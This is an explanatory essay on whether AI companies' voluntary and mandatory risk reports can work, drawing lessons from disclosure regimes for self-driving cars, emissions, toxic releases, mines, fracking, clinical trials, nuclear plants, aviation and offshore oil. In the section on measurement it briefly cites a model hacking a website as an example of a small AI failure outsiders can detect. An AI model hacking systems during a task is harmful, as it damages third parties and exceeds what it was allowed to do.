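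Only Waymo and General Motors had published an assessment when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

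The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The test programme had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan, and Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A frank self-assessment would have revealed facts like these, but Uber did not publish its first one until eight months after the crash.

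By the time of the board's report, 16 companies had filed assessments, although more than 80 were testing self-driving vehicles in the United States. Some assessments gave useful detail, while others were closer to marketing brochures. Contrary to the theory of unravelling, most companies filed nothing and kept testing.

The board asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough. The board can only make recommendations, and in June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, a deadline the agency later extended to five days. The first public data, released in June 2022, included 130 crashes of vehicles with self-driving systems and 392 of vehicles with driver assistance.

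The crash counts are hard to compare across companies because NHTSA didn't collect the mileage needed to turn them into crash rates, and a company whose cars automatically send back data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. There is also no good comparison group to show whether the self-assessments or the crash reports made the cars safer. But the order did give the agency facts about particular failures and a way to punish companies that hid them.

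Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows the difference mandatory reporting made. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. It had published a voluntary safety assessment years earlier, but nobody could have fined it for leaving a crash out of that document.

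Anthropic's August risk report falls between these two kinds of document. The company gave dates, numbers and causes for the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, as a good crash report would, though no agency had ordered it to describe the gap. But a rival that discovered a similar gap could probably keep quiet about it without breaking the California or New York law.

### Corporate climate reporting

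Companies have voluntarily reported their greenhouse gas emissions for about three decades. One of the first schemes was a registry that the US Department of Energy set up under a 1992 law. It let companies choose whether to report their total emissions or only the projects that had reduced them.

Suppose an electricity company emits 100 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It improves some old power stations, which saves 2 million tons, and opens a new coal plant that emits 7 million. Its emissions rise to 105 million tons, but it can truthfully report a project that saved 2 million.

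Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon showed in 2011 that this was roughly what happened. They compared the reductions that electricity companies reported to the registry with estimates of the same companies' actual emissions. As a group, the companies that took part increased their emissions while reporting reductions, whereas those that stayed out reduced theirs. Taking part had no significant effect on the carbon a company emitted per unit of electricity. Vidovic and Khanna cite this bias in voluntary reporting as their reason for studying 33/50 with data that companies were required to report.

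Later schemes asked for broader information but still let companies choose what to disclose. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Julia Bingler and colleagues studied companies that had endorsed a widely used set of recommendations for disclosing climate risks. The recommendations cover governance, strategy, risk management, and measurements and targets. The researchers trained a language model to identify these subjects in the reports of more than 800 companies, and found little sign that endorsing the recommendations had led companies to disclose much more. Companies disclosed more about governance and risk management than about strategy and numerical targets, which investors would find more useful.

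Counting sentences by subject is a crude way to judge a report, since one precise number may be as useful as pages of description. Readers of AI safety frameworks should still recognize the pattern. A company can more easily describe which committee reviews its models than state how likely those models are to cause a disaster, or what result would make it stop.

### What happened to the 2020 targets

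Many companies also set numerical emissions targets for 2020. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) traced what happened to these targets at 1,041 companies.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 9% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

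Most companies met their targets, although the pandemic probably helped some of them by reducing emissions in 2020. The study can't show how many would have made the same cuts without a target. More worryingly, companies were over three times as likely to stop reporting on a target as to admit missing it.

Jiang, Kim and Lu found news coverage of only three of the 88 missed targets. Share prices didn't react noticeably to the failures, and the companies' environmental ratings didn't fall. Yet these companies had received more favourable press coverage and better ratings when they first announced their targets.

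Anthropic's roadmap is better designed than most of these targets. The company has to report any goals it misses, which should make them harder to drop quietly. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and people like Mowshowitz read their documents line by line, so a missed safety goal at Anthropic would almost certainly get more attention than a missed emissions target at one of a thousand companies.

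Attention may not be enough, though. The embarrassment Karnofsky is counting on will fade if a company misses several goals and its customers and investors don't mind. Anthropic also grades its own work and can replace a hard goal with an easier one. Keeping every old goal on the public list, with its original wording and deadline, would at least make any such swap obvious. Having someone outside the company do the grading would also help.

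### How far the comparison goes

In all three industries, companies that could choose what to report tended to leave out what outsiders most needed to know. Outsiders usually learned it from information that companies couldn't select, such as factory emissions data, an accident investigation or records from power stations. Voluntary promises seem to have worked best for accidents at chemical plants, where keeping them also saved companies money. In climate reporting, companies were rewarded when they made a promise, and hardly anyone checked afterwards whether they had kept it.

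There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this record to AI. Responsible Care covered well over 100 companies, so each could hope to go unnoticed. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so campaigners, journalists and governments can watch each one. Some of Anthropic's disclosures are also much more damaging than anything a chemical company had to put in its annual self-assessment. Most of the studies compare companies that joined a scheme with companies that didn't, so they would miss any benefit that spread to both. If Anthropic's account of its broken filters led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to fix theirs, the industry would be safer, but Anthropic would look no better than its rivals in such a comparison.

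Other differences make AI a harder case. Chemical companies were subject to pollution and workplace safety laws throughout the years economists studied, so Responsible Care was never the only constraint on them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the work of self-regulation to the others. That temptation is stronger when companies are racing one another.

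Researchers could measure toxic releases at thousands of plants every year, but still took more than a decade to establish that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution. AI catastrophes are supposed to be rare enough that careless and careful companies could both go years without one. If risk reports weren't making models safer, the data might not show it until much too late.

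## Did disclosure work better elsewhere once the law required it?

Mandatory disclosure has worked better than voluntary disclosure, but not consistently. American mines had fewer injuries after a law made their owners put safety records in financial reports, and rivers near fracking wells became cleaner after states made drilling companies report on each well. The evidence for the most famous disclosure law, which covers toxic chemicals, is weaker than its reputation suggests. Most sponsors of clinical trials missed a legal deadline for posting their results, apparently without paying a fine. When two states published heart surgeons' death rates, some surgeons seem to have avoided the sickest patients.

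### Toxic chemicals

Economists judged Responsible Care using factory data from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in 1986 after the Bhopal disaster. The law requires factories to report their toxic releases but not to reduce them.

Investors noticed the first figures, which came out in 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, then found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their reported emissions by more than others in the same industry. By 1999, total reported releases had fallen 46% from their 1988 level, according to Graham (2002), in *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*

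These findings don't prove that publicity made factories cleaner. Nobody has comparable figures from before the law, so economists can't tell how fast releases were already falling, and other pollution rules were also getting stricter. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* concluded that toxic releases from oil refineries fell largely as a by-product of those rules. Where the inventory did help, Bui thought the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data. Share prices can't fully explain the improvement either, because Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that plants belonging to private companies, which have no public shares, improved faster than others.

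The inventory measures releases by weight, not toxicity. A factory that cuts its releases of a mild solvent by 1,000 pounds therefore looks better than one that cuts its releases of a potent carcinogen by 10 pounds. Doshi and colleagues found that large companies reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce their most harmful ones. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared states that only passed on the raw data with states that analysed it, and found that health risks fell in the states that analysed it.

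Factories also estimate their own releases, and some of the estimates look wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that factories reported. It also examined the first digit of each reported figure. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern that people who guess or invent numbers rarely reproduce. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) reported that the lead figures later became more accurate.

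*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a sceptical review of such laws, concludes that the apparent cuts were largely "paper changes". Some factories, for instance, moved their waste to other sites without producing less of it. The review probably goes too far in calling the law a failure, since the missing baseline makes it just as hard to prove that disclosure did nothing. But the 46% figure clearly doesn't measure what disclosure achieved. Researchers know this partly because the government had its own monitors, whereas outsiders have no equivalent for most of what an AI company reports about its models.

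### Mine safety

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to that year's Dodd-Frank Act, which was mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list their serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual filings. US companies must also file a special notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

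The mine safety regulator had already posted all of this information online, mine by mine, since 2000. But few people visited the site, and the owner listed there was often a subsidiary that outsiders couldn't easily trace to its parent company. The law therefore let economists test whether publicity matters when the facts are already public.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners did and did not have to file. The 2016 draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, covers 151 companies and uses data from 2002 to 2013. After the law, citations per inspection hour at those companies' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the comparison mines. The mines also became slightly less productive, at a cost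 of about 0.9% of revenue.

This is stronger evidence than any of the TRI studies offer. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade before the disclosure law, and they had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to both. The draft found no rise in the minor citations that companies could leave out, as there might have been if inspectors had gone easier on companies that now had to publish their citations. Injuries also fell, which suggests the mines really were safer.

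Investors' reactions seem to be part of the explanation. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.4% when it filed an imminent danger notice, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. The reaction was weaker when the same kind of order appeared only on the regulator's website. Senior executives also had to certify the accounts, so they could no longer easily claim they didn't know about a bad record.

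The study can't show whether the law prevented another disaster like the one at Upper Big Branch. The draft cites a count of only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few for this comparison. Everyday injuries are a reasonable guide to how carefully a company runs a mine, but AI companies may be able to reduce everyday failures without making a catastrophe much less likely.

### Fracking

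Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil and gas. Congress exempted most fracking from a federal law that protects drinking water, so many states introduced disclosure rules between 2010 and 2015. For each new well, the company must report its name, the exact location, the dates and the chemicals it used. Most of these reports go into FracFocus, a public online database.

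Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested what happened to rivers and lakes in 16 states after disclosure rules for fracking took effect. Fracking wells bring up very salty water from deep underground, and spills put bromide, chloride, barium and strontium into nearby streams. The economists used about 325,000 measurements of these substances, taken by government agencies and other groups from 2006 to 2019, so they didn't need to trust the companies' figures. Because the states acted at different times, the economists could compare areas with fracking and nearby areas without it, before and after each state's rules began.

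Concentrations of the salts fell by 9–14% after the disclosure rules took effect, although the change in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Areas with only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover, saw no significant fall. New wells had typically caused a spike in the salts three to six months after drilling began, and that spike shrank by 22%. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from less pollution per well. Even before the rules, typical concentrations near wells were well below toxic limits, so the health benefit may have been small.

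The forms list the chemicals a company pumps down a well, but the salts come up naturally from the rock. Water quality improved mainly because companies spilled less, which had little to do with the ingredients they disclosed. Bonetti and colleagues think disclosure worked by drawing attention to the wells. After the rules began, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's effect on the environment, protests became more common, and anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers. Water quality improved most in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in states that made companies file sooner.

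#### Trade secrets

Almost every state lets companies withhold the name of a fracking chemical that they consider a trade secret, and companies often do. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) examined 3.8 million entries on about 108,000 forms and found that companies had withheld 18% of the entries, or about six per form. By late 2018, around 87% of new forms left out at least one chemical. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of forms with a trade secret claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022.

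Legal requirements didn't stop fracking companies from withholding more information about their chemicals. An earlier study of 96,000 forms found that companies withheld 11% of entries between 2011 and 2013 and 16.5% over the next two years, according to ThinkProgress' *Fracking companies have been getting worse about disclosing the chemicals they use*. The researchers had expected more complete forms as more states made them compulsory, but companies seemed to have disclosed more when the forms were voluntary, Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds* reports. One possible reason is that the early volunteers had less to hide than the companies the law later forced to take part.

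The industry usually defends secrecy by arguing that a rival could copy a product from its list of ingredients. In 2016, FracFocus adopted a format designed to prevent this by letting companies list all the chemicals in a well without revealing which product each one came from. At first, 76% of forms in the new format withheld something, compared with 93% of forms in the old one. By the end of 2018, the new format's rate had risen to 88%, slightly higher than the old format's rate at that time. If companies withheld chemicals only because they feared copying, the new format should have helped for longer.

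AI companies give a similar reason for redacting their risk reports, and some of their secrets are probably worth more. But redaction can do more damage to a risk report than to a fracking form. Even with every chemical name blacked out, neighbours can learn from the form who is drilling, where and when, which seems to have been enough to make companies more careful. Bonetti and colleagues found a larger improvement in states where companies had to meet more conditions to claim a trade secret, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which left readers less able to judge how fast AI research is accelerating.

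Anthropic acknowledges each redaction, which is an improvement, but fracking companies also mark what they withhold, and they have withheld more over time. Marking redactions helps most if someone with access to the redacted material checks whether the reasons for withholding it are good, as METR did in its first two reviews.

### Clinical trials

Researchers have long tended to leave disappointing trial results unpublished, which can make a treatment look better than it is. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. By 2019, the maximum fine for failing to post results was about $12,000 a day, or $4.4 million a year.

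The first results required under the new rule came due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019.

| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

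The on-time rate stopped improving after July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that disorganisation caused some of the lateness. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst on-time rate, at 31%.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but found no public record that it had imposed any. An FDA analyst told them that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance". The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

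The law probably did some good. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that sponsors of earlier trials had posted only 13% of results within a year. The researchers had to guess which trials the law covered, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

The registry also makes missing results easy to spot. Sponsors have to register a trial long before they know its results, so anyone can work out when those results are due. DeVito and colleagues used this to build a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. People can similarly check whether an AI company has published a report with a new public model, but not whether it has reported on a model it uses only internally or an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

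### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, first by hospital and then by surgeon, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but no formula includes everything a surgeon can see. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 5% risk of death, and the surgeon can tell that the real risk is closer to 15%. Operating on that patient would, on average, worsen the surgeon's score, even if surgery is the patient's best hope.

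David Dranove and three colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using the records of elderly heart patients across the United States. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than expected from the trend elsewhere, a sign that surgeons or hospitals were turning sicker people away. The economists also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because a surgeon can't improve that group's results by choosing patients. In that group, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The report cards helped match very ill patients with the hospitals best able to treat them, but the economists concluded that the overall effect was harmful, at least in the short run.

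Defenders of the report cards point out that the death rate among elderly bypass patients in New York fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and that the share of patients who left the state for surgery didn't rise. Later research found that hospitals with poor scores lost some patients and then improved. Those are real benefits, but death rates among people who had surgery can't show whether the report cards helped patients overall, because the rates would also fall if surgeons refused the riskiest cases and some people who needed surgery went without it. The study's data also end in 1994, too early to show whether the gains eventually outweighed the harm.

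An AI company has no sick patients to turn away, but it can choose not to look for problems. Anthropic could report an eleven-month gap in its biological filters only because it had checked its contractors' platforms. If customers or officials judge companies by how many failures they disclose, the easiest way for a company to improve its record is to search less.

### Checking AI risk reports against the record

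Mandatory disclosure seems to have worked best when companies reported standardized facts about a harm that outsiders could observe, when the people receiving the reports could put pressure on the companies, and when leaving something out was risky.

| | Standard measure | Harm that others can see | Audience with leverage | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Pounds released, whatever the toxicity | Partly, through air monitors | Investors, state and local officials | Yes, but errors were hard to catch |
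| Mine safety | Inspectors' citations | Injuries | Investors | Yes, under securities law |
| Fracking | A form for each well, with many gaps | Salts in rivers | Local press and campaigners | Yes, but trade secrets are exempt |
| Clinical trials | Results in a set format | Rarely; patients can't tell | Doctors and researchers | Large on paper, none known by 2019 |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rates, open to gaming | Deaths | Hospitals and referring doctors | Little room for it, as the states published the rates |
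| AI risk reports | Almost none | Small incidents, but no catastrophe so far | Staff, investors, governments | Up to $1 million in California |

AI disclosure is weakest on measurement. Investors can compare mines by injuries per hour worked, but they can't compare AI companies by a rating of "low" because it has no fixed definition. Even with standard measures, assessors may round generously near a cut-off. Christensen and colleagues cite a study which found that hygiene inspectors in Los Angeles became more likely to give restaurants scores just above a grade boundary once customers could see the grades. Anthropic made a similarly close call, without an inspector, when it wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work. The closest AI has to a standard measure is California's legal definition of a critical safety incident, but the public won't learn which company reported which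 incidents.

The harm from AI is also hard for outsiders to see. Scientists could find a fracking company's spills in the river whatever the company wrote on its disclosure forms. People outside an AI company can sometimes detect small failures, such as a model hacking a website, and compulsory reports on these might work much as mine safety records did. But outsiders have no comparable test for whether a model might help someone build a weapon next year.

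AI companies are better placed on audience than the table might suggest. Fracking companies faced campaigners who could threaten their permission to drill, and leading AI companies face legislators who are considering new laws. A listed company such as Anthropic also has to care about its share price. But mining investors had reason to dislike an imminent danger notice, which could lead to fines or a closed mine, whereas news of faster AI research may please investors.

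California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, which gives its law more force than any voluntary scheme. The clinical trial law had much bigger fines, and most sponsors still missed the deadline. There are only a few leading AI companies, so it would be easier for an Attorney General to pursue each missing report than it was for the FDA to pursue 1,523 missing trials. Reports that arrive on time but omit an incident no outsider knows about will be harder to deal with.

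The mining law also had the advantage of government inspectors, who visited every underground mine at least four times a year, wrote the citations that companies later had to publish, and could shut a mine that was too dangerous. Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of adding publicity to that system. Nobody inspects AI companies in this way, so a law that copied only the disclosure requirement would rely on each company to identify and report its own violations.

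## How do nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil combine reporting with the power to stop work?

Some of the most candid safety reports in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil stay confidential or are published only with the names removed. They can still change what companies do, because these companies need official permission to operate and can lose it.

| | US nuclear power | US aviation | British offshore oil |
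|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A licence for each reactor | Certificates for aircraft designs, aircraft, airlines and pilots | An accepted safety case for each platform |
| Main safety reports | Industry inspectors' evaluations, kept confidential | Workers' accounts of mistakes, published without names | The safety case, which the regulator and workers' representatives can read |
| Who can stop work | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal Aviation Administration | Health and Safety Executive |

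### How the nuclear industry grades itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the rules wasn't enough, and that the industry should set and police higher standards itself. That year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than 100 interviews to describe how poor safety practices had been before the accident and how INPO helped to change them. The title refers to the risk that one company's accident could ruin all of them.

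INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team had 15 to 20 members, some on loan from other power companies. Teams watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies, look at maintenance and training, and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond what the law requires. The next team checks whether the plant has fixed the problems the last one found.

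At the end of a visit, the team gives the company's chief executive a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The grades grew out of a workshop for chief executives in 1983. INPO later showed the executives one another's grades at their annual meeting, so an executive who ran a bad plant had to sit among colleagues who knew it and whose own plants might suffer if that plant had an accident.

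The public doesn't see the grades. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO's reasons were that staff would be less open with inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper, and that a company under public attack would defend itself and do only what the law required. A federal court ruled in 1990 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could keep INPO's incident reports secret, and an appeals court agreed in 1992.

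But secrecy left the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public warning because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. People living nearby could still find many of the facts in the plants' own incident reports, but they wouldn't have learned that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had done.

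### What gives the grades force

INPO has no legal power over its members. If a company ignores it, INPO's chief executive first talks to the company's chief executive, then goes to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

That threat is serious because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) reports that a single insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States. INPO's members have agreed to let this insurer read the evaluations of their plants, including the grades, which the public can't see.

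The companies also share the cost of harm to the public. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* explains that each large plant carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every company in the scheme pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16.3 billion. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to care how other companies run their reactors.

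The NRC backs this system with the power to fine a company, order changes, or suspend or revoke a licence. Two of its inspectors work permanently at each plant. The agency receives about 300 safety concerns a year from workers and the public, and confirms about 20% of them. The resident inspectors have to read INPO's evaluations, but under the rules GAO described, they could not keep copies or use the evaluations as grounds for regulatory action. INPO must make sure that companies report any breach the law requires them to report.

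The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's private pressure depended on the NRC's power to shut plants. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, which was probably much more willing to listen because the closed plant was earning nothing. The company's two top executives left in 1988.

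A regulator can also hesitate to use its power. In late 2001, NRC staff prepared an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks in the reactor's lid. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel and left only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. INPO's regular evaluations hadn't caught the problem either.

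### Has peer inspection made reactors safer?

INPO's figures show a large improvement from the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of the power it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

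These numbers come from the organisation that wants credit for them, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Owners also had other reasons to improve, because the NRC was tightening its rules after Three Mile Island and a plant that rarely shuts down makes more money. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, criticised the NRC and counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, including some for problems the NRC had called "resolved" as early as 1978. The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, which is some evidence of safety, but meltdowns would be rare even in a fairly careless industry.

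The NRC now thinks the record justifies less inspection. In March 2026, it approved changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, reduce routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). One 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). From 2022 to 2024, the agency issued 30 notices of violation to operating reactors but no fines or orders. That may mean the plants are safe, the regulator is lenient, or some of each. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) already stated that the agency intended to minimise inspections that duplicated INPO's. If the NRC keeps cutting its own inspections, it will rely increasingly on the industry's assessment of itself.

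### Confidential reports from the cockpit

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

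The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes phone the sender for details, and then remove the names. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

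Reporting also earns limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence as long as they:

- sent NASA a report within ten days
- broke the rule by accident
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show that they were unfit for the job
- have had no violation on record for the past five years.

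The immunity is for individuals who made an honest mistake. It gives no protection to an airline that knowingly flies an unsafe plane.

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the FAA has certified the design, and an airline needs its own certificate to carry passengers. The FAA can also order repairs to every plane of a given type, or ground them all, as it did with the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013.

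US passenger airlines have become very safe, with no accident killing more than one person from February 2009 until January 2025. Nobody knows how much NASA's reporting system contributed, because engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved over the same decades. The reports can't even show whether a particular mistake is becoming more common, since people choose what to report.

Collecting warnings does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found in existing data that, on 15,214 occasions in a little over three years, a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within about a nautical mile of each other there while less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route during that time.

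### The 737 MAX

The FAA has far fewer engineers than the companies it oversees, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than older 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated by adding software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by itself. An early safety assessment assumed MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but several FAA officials who needed to know never learned of the change. The software also relied on a single sensor. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 it admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the system.

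In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 189 people died. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. In November, an American captain used NASA's reporting system to call the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane within a day, and Europe did so soon after. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months.

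The FAA had every power it needed, but it had judged the danger largely from what Boeing chose to tell it. When it finally used those powers, it required Boeing to redesign MCAS to compare two sensors and pilots to train for it in simulators, which no disclosure rule would have done. In January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of a newer MAX in flight, the FAA grounded 171 planes, and it then limited how many Boeing could build each month.

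### Britain's safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil for a while, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought that detailed rules had encouraged companies to tick off requirements without thinking about how their own platform might kill people. He recommended that each operator write a safety case, a structured argument that its platform is safe enough. He also recommended moving safety regulation from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Britain adopted both recommendations. Since the mid-1990s, platforms have been allowed to operate in British waters only if the regulator has accepted their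 safety cases.

The operator has to identify everything that could cause a major accident, show that it controls those dangers, and explain how people would survive and escape. It must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. Suppose 100 people work on a platform, and a stronger fire wall would halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills them all, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, the wall would save one life on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the operator has to build the wall if it costs £3 million, but could probably refuse if it costs £100 million.

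The operator remains responsible for the platform after the regulator accepts its safety case, and acceptance doesn't mean the regulator vouches for the platform. The operator must review the case at least every five years and have independent specialists check the most important equipment. It commits an offence if it doesn't follow the procedures described in the case. Inspectors can also halt dangerous work immediately.

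Since Piper Alpha, Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale, and reported gas and oil leaks have fallen considerably. But such disasters were always rare, and the industry brought in better equipment over the same period. In the 2000s, inspectors still found badly maintained safety equipment on many ageing platforms whose safety cases the regulator had accepted.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the plane was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

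### From voluntary to compulsory in the Gulf of Mexico

The United States moved more slowly. In the early 1990s, its offshore regulator considered requiring companies to adopt a safety management system, but let them try a voluntary standard instead. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, published one in 1993. Many companies, but not all, adopted at least parts of it, and the industry resisted later attempts to make it compulsory.

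On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Executives were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That record covered the kind of accidents companies usually count, but it did not measure the risk of a blowout.

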